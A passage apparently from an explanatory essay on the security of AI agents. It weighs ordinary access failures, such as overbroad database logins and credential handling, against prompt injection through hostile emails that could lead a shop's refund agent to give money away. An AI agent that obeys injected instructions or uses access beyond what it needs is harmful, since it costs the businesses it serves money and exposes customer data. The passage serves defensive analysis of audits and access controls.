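A SOC 2 auditor gives reasonable, not absolute, assurance about the controls a company has described, so the September refund does not make the auditor's opinion wrong. But the retailers asked for the report because they wanted to know whether the agent would give their money away. The shop could avoid the misunderstanding by stating next to the report that nobody tested the agent with hostile emails.

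Some evidence supports the claim about ordinary failures. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that most attackers could still make more money from phishing or ransomware than from attacking agents. It also finds familiar mistakes in the tools agents use, such as excessive permissions and careless handling of credentials. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports basic security gaps in a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The LiteLLM and Amazon Q cases and the open customer database that Zhou and colleagues found were also ordinary access failures.

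None of this evidence measures losses. Anthropic's comparison with phishing is an informed opinion without figures, and the company says the threats it lists come from its own research rather than observed incidents. A scan of six projects identified weak code rather than actual thefts. EchoLeak shows that real products can also fail without a stolen credential, though it has no known victims. Establishing what causes "most losses" would require claims data from insurers or payment companies, with a cause for each loss.

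The two kinds of failure also combine. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a weak configuration can turn a local prompt manipulation into a much wider breach. In the shop's case, giving the database login narrower access would reduce the harm from both an injection and an ordinary question about someone else's parcel.

That login is also the best test of the claim that existing controls address ordinary failures. The login is an ordinary access problem, but the April access review approved it, and the auditor accepted the review because the shop's policy allowed such broad access.
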